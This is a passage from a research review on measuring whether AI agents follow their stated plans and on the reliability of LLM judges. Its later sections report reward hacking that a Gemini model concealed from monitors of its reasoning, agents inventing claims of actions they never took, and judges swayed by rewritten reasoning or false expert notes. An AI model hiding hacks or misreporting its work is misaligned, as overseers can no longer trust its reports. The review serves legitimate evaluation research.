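The comparison is cleaner for Flash-Lite than for Haiku. Haiku's tag result has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4–1.2%. An interval that narrow would require nearly 2,000 decisions, but Haiku made only 387 with the step-by-step prompt. The tag result seems to come from another run, where the prompt asked for short labelled lines, so some of Haiku's improvement could come from the different prompt.

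Matching the tag is also an easy test, because the tag states an intention for only one step. A mismatch rate of 1–2% shows that these models rarely contradict a decision they have just written down, but it isn't much evidence about whether they follow plans with many steps.

### When the decision breaks the stated rule

Wang also tested whether the decision followed from the agent's own reasoning. In this run, the agent wrote its estimated chance of winning the hand (its equity), the pot odds (the price of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule, and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one example, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule, which required a raise, but it called because the hand had "marginal strength".

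Haiku produced 1,928 fully labelled decisions, and 62.1% matched a reference action based on simulated equity. Wang could classify 653 of the errors. In 37.8% of them, Haiku's estimate of its equity was too far off, and 28.8% were borderline. In the remaining 218 (33.4%), the inputs were reasonable and Haiku misapplied its own rule. These misapplications made up 11.3% of Haiku's labelled decisions, compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

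The mismatch is therefore 0.7% if evaluators treat Haiku's decision as the commitment, and at least 11.3% if they treat the rule as the commitment. The second figure is a minimum because Wang counted a misapplied rule only when the decision also differed from the reference action.

Almost all of Haiku's misapplications (99.5%) were on the cautious side, which Wang attributes to hedging. But that figure depends partly on how often the rule called for a raise, because raising is the most aggressive option and any departure from it is an error towards caution. A follow-up experiment provides better evidence of hedging. When the prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualitative caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so the model could evidently do the arithmetic in many of the cases where it had overridden the rule. These results don't show whether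 the written reasoning produced the decision at all, and testing that requires editing the reasoning.

### Diary commitments in CivBench

An agent has many more opportunities to drop a commitment in a long game. Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, tested agents on Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. A playbook told every agent to keep a diary, which included a field for concrete actions over the next 5–10 turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted commitments from this field and labelled each one as executed, partly executed or not executed within the next $K$ turns. The score is

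$$\text{RAG@}K = \frac{Y + 0.5P}{N}$$

where $Y$ is the number of executed commitments, $P$ the number partly executed and $N$ the total. RAG stands for "reflection–action gap", although a higher score means a smaller gap.

| Window | All commitments | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 40.8% | 33.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% |
| 10 turns | 57.7% | 48.2% | 65.8% | 63.2% |
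| 20 turns | 63.4% | 57.3% | 68.4% | 66.9% |

These scores are based on 142 commitments from 27 diary entries in 13 games. Andrews and colleagues did not choose the entries at random, and they lost seven more entries, six of them from GPT-5.4, because the software couldn't read the labelling model's output. They present the results as a description of this sample, not a ranking. The percentages fit totals of 55 commitments for Claude, 19 for Gemini and 68 for GPT-5.4, which add up to 142. If those totals are right, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 at ten turns equals about half a commitment.

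The choice of window matters because commitments can have their own deadlines. In a sample diary entry from turn 87, the agent plans to found a city on turn 89. Founding it on turn 96 would count as success in a ten-turn window, even though it would be seven turns late. A building planned for turn 95 could be on schedule and still count as a failure in a five-turn window. Because the playbook calls for plans up to ten turns ahead, some commitments that fail at five turns were probably not due yet. Measuring each commitment against its own deadline, where it has one, would avoid both errors.

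The score also depends on how much credit partly executed commitments receive. After 20 turns, 27.5% of commitments were unexecuted and 18.3% were partly executed, which leaves 54.2% fully executed. The score is therefore 54.2% with no credit for partial execution, 63.4% with half credit and 72.5% with full credit.

One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the commitments and agreed with the model on 92% (kappa of 0.87). This is good evidence that the labels are accurate. But the sample contained only commitments the model had extracted, so the check doesn't measure how many the model missed.

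The commitments also vary in difficulty. "Check victory progress" takes a single tool call, so failing to do it is hard to justify. "Build campuses in new cities" is possible only once the agent has new cities. The score gives both the same weight, and it counts a sensible change of plan as a failure.

Andrews and colleagues also acknowledge that the diary itself elicits the plans. An agent required to fill in a planning field may list actions it would not otherwise have planned, and then ignore them. Writing the diary could also help the agent remember what it meant to do. Without a comparison to similar runs with no diary, the size and direction of the diary's effect are unknown.

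### Thoughts and next actions in software agents

If an agent writes a thought before each action, an evaluator can compare them step by step. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) did this by hand for 120 runs of three bug-fixing agents, 2,822 steps in total. They labelled an action as aligned if it logically followed from the thought before it. They found that 1.4% of actions were misaligned for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover.

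Misalignment was more common in failed runs. The rate was 3.5% in failed runs and 1.0% in successful runs for OpenHands, and 4.8% and 0% for AutoCodeRover. Bouzenia and Pradel also report that 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a misaligned action, compared with 1 of its 10 successful runs. But its failed runs were longer, averaging 40 steps compared with 22 for successful runs. At 1.4% per step, about 43% of 40-step runs would contain at least one misaligned action, so length alone would roughly account for the 12 in 30.

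A single misalignment can still set a run back. In one run, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The run continued for more than 30 steps after that.

### Execution gaps and reasoning gaps in phone agents

Agents that operate phone apps allow a stricter comparison, because researchers have recorded the correct next action for many screens. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another*, ask whether the agent's action is correct and whether its thought implies the correct action. For the second question, another model reads the thought along with the screenshot and any history, and produces the action it takes the thought to imply. This gives four outcomes. The figures here are for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the AITZ benchmark:

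| | Action correct | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought implies the correct action** | 54.2% | 11.9% (execution gap) |
| **Thought implies another action** | 4.7% (reasoning gap) | 29.2% |

The two gaps do not add up to the total rate of inconsistency. In the bottom-right cell, the thought and the action are both wrong, but the agent may still have done what it said if they are wrong in the same way.

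Dong and colleagues tested six models on three benchmarks. Each cell below gives the execution gap and then the reasoning gap, in percent.

| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
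| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The execution gap is larger in 14 of the 18 cases. Dong and colleagues conclude that these models' main difficulty is turning correct reasoning into a correct action. They also report that both gaps shrink as models grow, but that the execution gap stays above 10% even at 72 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with the 9.2% in their table for two models a tenth of that size.

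The model that interprets the agent's thoughts was compared with human annotators only on cases where two annotators agreed with each other. It matched them on 77–94% of those cases, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Its errors are therefore about as common as the gaps it is supposed to measure, which makes the main conclusion difficult to accept as it stands.

Some of these errors probably bias the results towards the conclusion. The interpreting model sees the screen, so it may work out the correct action even when the thought is vague. If the agent then acts wrongly, the step is counted as an execution gap. Dong and colleagues used AgentCPM-GUI-8B as the interpreter. It was trained on Chinese apps and chose the correct action 91% of the time on CAGUI, a benchmark of such apps. The other agents scored 61–71%, and most of them had their largest execution gaps on this benchmark. They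 may struggle to act on good reasoning in unfamiliar apps, as Dong and colleagues suggest, or the interpreter may be working out the correct action itself. Running the interpreter without the thoughts would show how often it can do so.

Strict matching also creates gaps. In Dong and colleagues' example of a reasoning gap, the agent plans to tap the back button in the corner of the screen but then uses the phone's own back command, which is the recorded correct action. Most people would say that the agent did what it intended.

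Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, compare an agent's thought directly with its action. Three models each interpret the thought 32 times, and each model's most common answer counts as its vote. The method then compares the majority vote with the agent's action. On 648 hand-picked cases, it was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 81–88% for the individual models.

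They then applied the method to 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B and found that 24.9% were inconsistent. The agent chose the correct action in 73.7% of consistent steps and 18.3% of inconsistent ones. The gap suggests that inconsistency goes with failure, but the interpreting models could also produce it. If they tend to find the correct action from the screen, they will agree with the agent when it is right and disagree when it is wrong, regardless of the agent's thought.

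Qu and colleagues examined 108 inconsistent steps, and in 37% the agent performed the right kind of action on the wrong target. For example, an agent may mean to tap "confirm" but hit the button beside it, which is an error of aim rather than a change of intention. Such errors are one reason to expect higher mismatch rates for phone agents than for Bouzenia and Pradel's software agents, whose actions only had to follow logically from the thought.

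### Which choices move the score most

Several of these studies make it possible to change one measurement choice and see what happens to the score.

| Choice | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 5 or 20 turns (Andrews and colleagues) | 40.8% or 63.4% executed | 23 points |
| Phrase parser or decision tag, Flash-Lite (Wang) | 22.0% or 1.8% mismatch | 20 points |
| No credit or full credit for partial execution, at 20 turns (Andrews and colleagues) | 54.2% or 72.5% executed | 18 points |
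| Count or exclude replies that ask for details (Tang and colleagues) | 16.4% or 7.6% of promises without a tool call | 9 points |

The time window moves the score by the most points, mostly between 5 and 10 turns, but the choice between free text and a tag has a greater effect on what a reader would conclude. The Civilization agents left many commitments unfinished under every window. The poker agents appear to contradict themselves in more than a fifth of their decisions with the phrase parser, but hardly ever with the tag. Researchers can also account for the window and partial credit by publishing the number of commitments in each category at each horizon. A reader can't use those counts to correct for extraction errors, because that requires checking the extracted commitments against the original text by hand.

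Asking the agent for an explicit commitment removes most of the extraction problem, but the answer may carry little information. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), a judge model rated how firmly each agent committed to complying before the agent came under pressure not to. Every agent in every run scored at least 4 out of 5. The "say–do gap" of 2.9–6.2% is therefore just each model's rate of non-compliance, and knowing what an agent had said would not have helped predict which runs would fail.

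## Language-model judges of plan adherence

A language-model judge can read a whole trajectory and decide whether the agent followed its plan, without needing matching rules for each benchmark. It can match the planned step "see what the tests cover" to a command that opens the test file, even though the two share hardly any words. But the score then depends on a second model, whose mistakes are harder to predict than those of a rule.

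*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt for a language-model judge of plan adherence and an unusually detailed validation of the judge. GPA stands for Goal–Plan–Action, and plan adherence is one of the framework's several criteria.

### What the judge receives

The judge receives the trajectory, with plans and actions together, and a prompt in two parts. A fixed part defines plan adherence for any agent. A custom part describes the particular agent, shows one or two adherence errors that people found in its other trajectories, and sets out the format of the answer. The prompt prescribes these steps:

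1. Find the plan. Look for a section labelled as a plan, and if there is none, infer the plan from the agent's thinking or to-do list. If that fails too, report that there is no plan.
2. Find any later plans, and compare each one with the actions between it and the next.
3. Check the steps one by one, and cite the identifier of the log entry for every deviation.
4. Write out the evidence, then give a score from 0 to 3.

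In the first step, the judge may not use the agent's actions to fill gaps in the plan. Otherwise, it could reconstruct a vague plan from the log and then find that the log matches it perfectly. The order within the last step also matters, because *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges that must give the score first tend to make up a rationale to fit it.

A score of 3 means the agent completed every step and deviated only for stated reasons outside its control. A score of 0 means it skipped, reordered or replaced several steps without a meaningful explanation. The prompt gives the same description for scores of 1 and 2.

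On the date parser task, the agent edited the code before writing a test and gave no reason, so it would probably get a 1 or a 2. If it had written "a quick edit will show me where the fault is", the same six actions might have scored higher, because the rubric gives credit for explained deviations. The score therefore depends partly on what the agent writes about its actions.

### One judge per criterion

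Agent GPA uses separate judges for criteria such as plan quality, plan adherence, tool selection and efficiency. An agent can follow a poor plan perfectly, and a single overall score would not show whether the fault lay in the plan or in the agent's adherence to it. Jia and colleagues also argue that a judge checking every criterion at once will overlook subtle errors.

They tested this on TRAIL, a collection of trajectories in which experts had marked the errors. The trajectories came from a research agent answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The research agent has a manager agent that writes a plan and delegates to a search agent, which writes its own plan and refines it after at most four tool calls. The test set had 59 trajectories and 281 marked errors. Annotators assigned each error to one or more of the criteria, and they assigned 65 errors to plan adherence.

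Six specialized judges together found 267 of the 281 errors (95%), while a general-purpose judge found at most 154 (55%). The reported precision and recall imply that the tool selection judge alone found about 156 of the errors, and the logical consistency judge about 152. Each did roughly as well as the general judge, so the advantage comes from pooling six sets of findings. The specialized prompts may well be why the judges find different errors, but comparing them with six runs of the general judge would be fairer.

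The low agreement between judges is better evidence for keeping them separate. On whether a trajectory contains any failure, the kappa between the plan adherence judge and each of the other five ranged from −0.06 to 0.26. This gives the adherence score discriminant validity, meaning that it is not just a general impression of how well the agent did.

### 58 errors caught and 53 other flags

The plan adherence judge had a *recall* of 0.892, which is the share of real adherence errors that it found, and a *precision* of 0.523, which is the share of its flags that were real adherence errors. These figures correspond to the following counts:

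| | Adherence error | Other error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flagged it** | 58 | 53 | 111 |
| **Judge did not flag it** | 7 | 163 | 170 |
| **Total** | 65 | 216 | 281 |

Nearly half of the flags therefore look like false alarms. Jia and colleagues say the human labels are incomplete. When they reviewed the judges' output by hand, they found real errors that TRAIL's experts had missed. They believe that counting these as false alarms understates the judges' precision.

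The 53 flags don't seem to be new errors that the experts missed, though the judges may well have found some. The judge's reported accuracy is 0.787, or 221 out of 281, which is what the table gives if it covers only the errors that experts had marked. Jia and colleagues also report precision by severity, and their figures divide the 53 flags into 8 low-impact, 29 medium-impact and 16 high-impact errors. Only marked errors have a severity rating, so the 53 can't include any that the experts missed.

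These flags appear to mark errors that the annotators assigned to other criteria. Either the annotators missed that the errors also broke the plan, or the judge labels other kinds of error as departures from the plan. Flags on steps that no expert marked seem to be left out of the calculation. If so, the judge's precision over everything it flags could be higher or lower than 0.523.

To find out, researchers could mix steps that the judge flagged with steps that it didn't, and ask annotators which ones depart from the plan without telling them which were flagged. The share of flagged steps that the annotators confirm would estimate the judge's precision without relying on TRAIL's labels, and any unflagged steps that they mark as departures would be ones the judge missed.

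The recall figure may be too high, because the three annotators who checked whether the judge had found each error already knew what the error was and may have read vague remarks generously. An automated verifier put the tool calling judge's recall at 78.6%, compared with 96.9% under human review. There is also little evidence about how well the judge detects small departures from a plan. Of the 65 adherence errors, 52 were high-impact and only two were low-impact, and the judge missed both of the low-impact ones.

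Jia and colleagues recommend the plan adherence judge for debugging, where a person reviews every flag. That seems right, especially since the judge cited the correct log entry for 56 of the 65 errors. The judge is a weaker basis for ranking agents, because a difference in scores could come from errors unrelated to the plan.

### Planted faults and clean parents

Researchers can avoid human labels by planting the errors themselves. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk with a written refund procedure, which works like an instructed plan: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or escalate, and reply. A script produced trajectories that follow the procedure correctly, and software then planted a single fault in copies of them, such as a refund without the eligibility check. The correct trajectory from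 which a faulty copy was made is called its *clean parent*.

Mohammadi measures *paired discrimination*, written $\Delta$, over the faulty trajectories whose parents the judge also read:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty trajectories flagged} - \text{share of their clean parents flagged}$$

Recall alone can make a judge look better than it is, which is why $\Delta$ subtracts the rate at which the judge flags the clean parents. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, so it could not detect four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. Its recall on these faults was still 34% to 76%, but it flagged the clean parents just as often, which made $\Delta$ zero. A smaller model, told to check every step, had a recall of 99% because it flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, including every clean one. Agent GPA reports a recall of 0.892 without comparing it to the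 flag rate on clean trajectories.

On those four fault types, Mohammadi also varied what the judge saw and what it had to do:

| The judge sees | Its task | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

The middle judge had all the evidence but often didn't use it. It flagged only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy. Agent GPA's instruction to check each step therefore probably helps judges catch such deviations.

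A perfect score is encouraging for a model of only 14 billion parameters, but the test was easy because the procedure never changes, each faulty trajectory has one fault, and the clean trajectories all come from the same script. Mohammadi then had the same model act as the agent in 60 episodes. A rule-based checker found problems in 13 of them, and the step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13. The seven it missed all ended after the order lookup with a reply that sounded like a resolution, a kind of early stop that the planted faults did not include.

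The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean trajectories, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of trajectories contained a fault, nearly half of the judge's flags could be wrong.

No equivalent test exists yet for Agent GPA's plan adherence judge, but one would be easy to build. Researchers could take trajectories that follow the agent's own plan, remove or reorder one step, and compare the judge's flags on both versions. Any flag on the unedited version would be a false alarm, even if the human labels are incomplete.

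### Repeatability, agreement and validity

Jia and colleagues compared the plan adherence judge with humans on scores for whole trajectories as well as on individual errors. On the 59 test trajectories, the judge's scores and the human scores had a correlation of 0.917 and a kappa of 0.77. With scores of 1 and 2 merged, they matched 86% of the time.

They also had the judge score every trajectory five times and calculated *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure of agreement that handles any number of raters and can treat a large gap between scores as worse than a small one:

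$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between scores of the same trajectory, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled across trajectories. As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. The plan adherence judge had an alpha of 0.83, so rescoring a trajectory usually gives a similar result.

A repeatable score can still be wrong, because a model may make the same mistake every time. In Mohammadi's experiment, a majority vote over three readings by the same judge was no better than a single reading. The vote missed 42 replies to which agents had added an invented promise, and in 32 of these the judge missed the promise in all three readings.

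Jia and colleagues also used software to rewrite the plan quality prompt until the judge's scores varied less, which raised alpha from 0.63 to 0.81. Giving every plan the same score would also have eliminated variation, but alpha would not have risen, so the judge must still have been telling plans apart. The higher alpha doesn't show that its scores reflected how good the plans were.

A judge's agreement with people is stronger evidence than its agreement with itself, but it still shows only that the scoring is reliable, not that it is valid. When people disagree, as Oota and colleagues' annotators did over free-form plans, a judge can agree closely with one annotator because it interprets the rubric the same way. In the Agent GPA study, one annotator scored each trajectory and another verified the scores. Agreement between annotators on the test set was 0.67 across all criteria, and the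 study reports no separate figure for plan adherence.

The judge's task was also easier than usual in this study because the agent labels its plans and replans on a fixed schedule, which the judge's prompt describes. A correlation of 0.917 is good evidence that the judge can score such an agent roughly as a person would, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for an agent whose plans are scattered through its thoughts.

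### Trajectories without a plan

Jia and colleagues also tested Agent GPA on a coding agent and a data-analysis agent. Neither agent's trajectories contained explicit plans, so they left out the plan adherence judge, even though the judge's prompt allows it to infer a plan from the agent's thinking. Their claim that the framework generalizes across agents therefore doesn't extend to plan adherence, which they validated on a single system.

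At least one open-source evaluation tool awards full marks when it finds no plan. How a tool scores missing plans can affect the overall score more than the agent's behaviour does. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent writes a plan in 40 of 100 trajectories and averages 0.60 on those, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the other 60 trajectories | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.60 |
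| Full marks | 0.84 |
| Zero | 0.24 |

When a trajectory without a plan gets full marks, the agent can raise its average by writing fewer plans. If it stopped writing plans in half of the 40 trajectories and still averaged 0.60 on the other 20, its score would rise to 0.92 with no change in its actions. A judge that overlooks a plan in free text will also give the trajectory full marks, because it will treat the trajectory as having no plan.

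Excluding trajectories without a plan is more defensible, but the average then covers only tasks where the agent chose to plan, which may be unusually hard or unusually routine. Readers therefore also need the share of trajectories with a plan. In the example, "0.60 on the 40% of trajectories with a plan" is clear, whereas 0.84 could describe an agent that usually follows its plans or one that rarely makes them.

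### Knowing how the run ended

An adherence judge's input includes the final answer and any test results. Evidence that the agent failed may lead the judge to report more deviations, in which case the score would also reflect task success. Agent GPA's prompt partly guards against this by telling the judge to count an omitted step as a deviation, whatever its effect on the final output. It isn't clear how well such instructions work.

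Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how much someone else's opinion of the outcome can sway a judge. Their judges decided whether an agent had completed its task, and they could inspect the result with tools, for example by querying a database. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts, then asked for three more after adding a note that said a domain expert had reviewed the trajectory and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the trajectory overturned about one in ten.

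A majority of three doesn't remove all random variation, so a few of these verdicts might have changed even without the note. But the judges' explanations suggest the note had a real effect. In 67–75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

In a second experiment, a judge read failed trajectories and marked which types of error they contained, which is closer to what an adherence judge does. It marked many more types when told in a note that an error was present, but being asked only to check had much less effect.

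Earlier scores can accidentally remain in a judge's prompt when the judge evaluates something again. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how these scores affect the new evaluation. The study tried remedies on only one combination of model and task, where neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the anchoring effect.

None of these experiments measures how knowing the outcome affects a judge's adherence score, and an expert's note is a stronger hint than a failed test in a long log. A direct test would keep the plan and the actions, remove the final answer and test results, and score the trajectory again. Any consistent change in the score would be leakage from the outcome, except where the plan itself calls for those results.

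### Judged plan quality and task success

Oota and colleagues adapted the Agent GPA rubric to score plan quality and plan adherence, with Gemma-4-26B as the judge. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, rated plan quality was barely related to whether agents succeeded. None of the 20 correlations they report exceeded 0.181 in absolute value, and 11 were negative. Each was calculated from 134 tasks, so a correlation smaller than about 0.17 could easily be due to chance, and only one of the 20 was larger.

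Average plan quality also didn't track success. When DeepSeek-V4 had its plan only as text, its plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 for quality and it succeeded on 48% of tasks. When software carried out the plan one step at a time, plan quality again averaged 2.84, but the agent succeeded on 64% of tasks. With a method that tries several plans and keeps the best attempt, plan quality fell to 2.53 and success rose to 91%, though the extra attempts must account for part of that increase.

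The judge may be bad at recognizing good plans, or most of the plans may have been good enough that success depended on what happened afterwards. Average plan quality was at least 2.44 in nine of the ten combinations of model and method, which leaves little variation for success to correlate with. A benchmark with a wider range of plans, or a set of deliberately damaged ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

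The result is weak evidence against leakage, because quality scores that depended heavily on the outcome would have correlated with success. But it comes from the plan quality judge. An adherence judge has to examine the agent's actions much more closely, so the outcome has more opportunity to influence its scores.

### Long trajectories and familiar models

Many of the raw TRAIL logs were too long to fit in the judge's context. Jia and colleagues shortened them by removing repeated messages, which should lose little information. The judge may still overlook parts of a log that fits, and they cite earlier research in which judges missed important details in long, complex trajectories.

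Length can also mislead a judge. *BabelJudge* (2026) defines *trajectory-length bias* as a preference for the longer of two trajectories, whether or not the extra steps add anything. In the data for *AJ-Bench*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), successful agents usually took fewer steps than failed ones, so they deliberately included long successes and short failures to prevent a judge from doing well on length alone.

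A trajectory's length could raise or lower an adherence judge's score, as it could with the rule-based scores. Adding forty harmless file reads to a trajectory and scoring it again can test for this. The score should stay the same unless the plan forbids extra reading.

Judges may also favour agents built on their own model or a related one. Earlier studies found that language models prefer their own writing, but there is little evidence on whether this extends to trajectories. Brown and colleagues report one suggestive result in a footnote. On two datasets of trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the false notes changed Sonnet 4.6's verdicts less often than Claude Opus 4.7's.

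That is consistent with self-preference but is a poor test of it, because a judge that favoured its own trajectories should be less likely to accept a note claiming failure and more likely to accept one claiming success, and the two effects could cancel in an overall rate. A better test would have judges from several model families score agents from those same families, then check whether each judge scores agents from its own family higher than the other judges do.

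### The agent's account of its work

A trajectory mixes actions with the agent's description of them, and a judge may rely on the description. This is a particular risk with the Agent GPA rubric, under which the judge checks whether the agent gave reasons for deviating from its plan. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged shifted judges' verdicts towards success, and that the remedies tested helped only partly.

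Mohammadi's invented promises are a simpler example. One agent followed the refund procedure but ended its reply by claiming that it had also cancelled a subscription. The log shows no cancellation. The judge checked all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and reported a confidence of 0.92. Of four such invented claims, it caught one every time and the other three once in 42 cases. Checking each step against a procedure evidently doesn't lead a judge to check the agent's claims against the log.

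Judges perform better when they have tools. Shi and colleagues compared judges that only read a trajectory with judges that could also inspect the resulting files, databases or screens. With tools, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In the date parser example, a judge with tools could run the test itself instead of accepting the agent's statement that it passed.

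But the final state doesn't always show the order in which the agent worked. A working parser and a passing test look the same whether the agent wrote the test first or last, so an adherence judge still has to rely on the log. Brown and colleagues' judges also had tools, and they often deferred to the note after finding the right answer.

A judge could score each trajectory twice, once in full and once with only the plans, the actions and what the environment returned. Any difference between the scores would come from the agent's commentary. The full-trajectory score may still be right, because a good reason for departing from the plan may appear only in the commentary. A person could then check whether the log supports that reason.

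### When training affects the written reasoning

The problem gets harder if developers train agents on what the agents write. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which this happened by accident. The model's written reasoning was subject to a penalty for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

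Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model discussed shortcuts less openly over the course of training, with hacking-related terms appearing 61% less often in its reasoning. Yet features of its solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

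If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model did not mention about 11 of the original 100, compared with 46 of the 126. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so most of the 61% drop must have come from the model writing less about each hack. Someone monitoring the language of the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

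Google based this on a small training run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the thoughts, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the case to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same could happen with plans if developers used an adherence score as a training reward. The agent could raise its score by following its plans more closely or by writing plans that are harder to break. For the date parser, the plan "fix the bug and check the result" would fit almost any log in which the agent edits the code and runs something afterwards.

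## Justified changes of plan and fidelity to the goal

If the date parser's bug turns out to be in another file, such as a table of month names, the agent has good reason to correct the table instead of the parser. An adherence score like CivBench's is the same whether the agent skipped the planned edit for this reason or because it lost track of what it was doing. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to decide when an agent should stick to its plan.

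### Commitment and reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of human intention in the 1980s. He argued that intending to do something is more than wanting to do it and expecting to. A person who intends to take the early train on Tuesday treats the matter as settled. They work out how to get to the station, turn down an invitation to breakfast, and don't compare the train with the bus again every time they think about the trip. People tend not to reconsider their plans because thinking takes time and because they build other plans on top of them. But there are limits, and a rail strike should make the traveller reconsider.

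In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) turned this idea into a formal account of when an agent may drop a goal. Roughly, the agent keeps the goal until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that the goal is impossible to achieve, or that its reason for pursuing the goal no longer applies. Our agent planned to edit the parser because it thought the bug was there. Once it learns otherwise, it can drop that step and remain fully committed to fixing the bug.

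Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, described three strategies for an agent that intends to bring about an outcome $\varphi$. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.)

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes $\varphi$ has come about |
| Single-minded | it believes $\varphi$ has come about, or no longer believes $\varphi$ is possible |
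| Open-minded | it believes $\varphi$ has come about, or no longer has $\varphi$ as a goal |

If the user says midway through the run that they have switched to another date library, only the open-minded agent stops, because fixing the old parser is still possible. A plain adherence score gives the most credit to blind commitment. An evaluator who prefers one of the other strategies needs to know what the agent believed when it departed from the plan. A log doesn't record beliefs, so the closest evidence is what the environment had returned by then.

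The right amount of commitment also depends on the task. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and the agent scores by reaching them. A bold agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because bold agents kept heading for holes that had already gone. Reconsidering in response to particular events, such as the target hole disappearing, was a useful compromise.

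Language-model agents show a similar pattern. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and varied how often it wrote a plan. Its average reward was 0.343 with no plans, 0.379 with a plan every four steps, and 0.349 with a plan before every action, which used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps. In a second environment, agents had to find a route through a partly hidden graph. The agents that planned before every action doubled back the most, and Paglieri and colleagues suggest that these agents kept changing their plans. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot.

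No level of adherence is therefore right for every task. An agent that completes 70% of its first plan may be following it too loosely if it is working on a stable codebase, but too rigidly if it is trading stocks.

### Scoring against the latest plan

Evaluations usually handle a change of plan by comparing each action with the plan in force at the time. Jia and colleagues' judge does this when it finds more than one plan in a trajectory. An agent that learns the bug is elsewhere can then write a new plan, follow it and get full marks.

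An agent that has learned nothing new can also revise its plan. After reading the parser, it might decide to edit straight away and write a new plan: "edit the parser, write a test, run the test." The premature edit is now the first step of the current plan. If the agent writes a new plan before every action, only the first step of each plan is tested. The score then measures whether the agent does what it has just said it will do next, which the poker agents almost always did.

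Oota and colleagues ran several kinds of software-controlled execution on ALFWorld's household tasks and tabulated how many planned steps the agent completed within its budget of actions. The fixed-plan executor wrote one plan and never revised it. The replanning executor carried out one step at a time and revised the rest when necessary. The subgoal executor split the task into parts, each with its own steps. The last column comes from a separate table of task success.

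| Executor | Model | Planned steps completed | Runs with whole plan completed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | DeepSeek | 0.871 | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| | Qwen | 0.864 | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| | Gemma | 0.930 | 72.9% | 51.5% |
| Replanning | DeepSeek | 1.000 | 100% | 63.3% |
| | Qwen | 1.000 | 100% | 66.2% |
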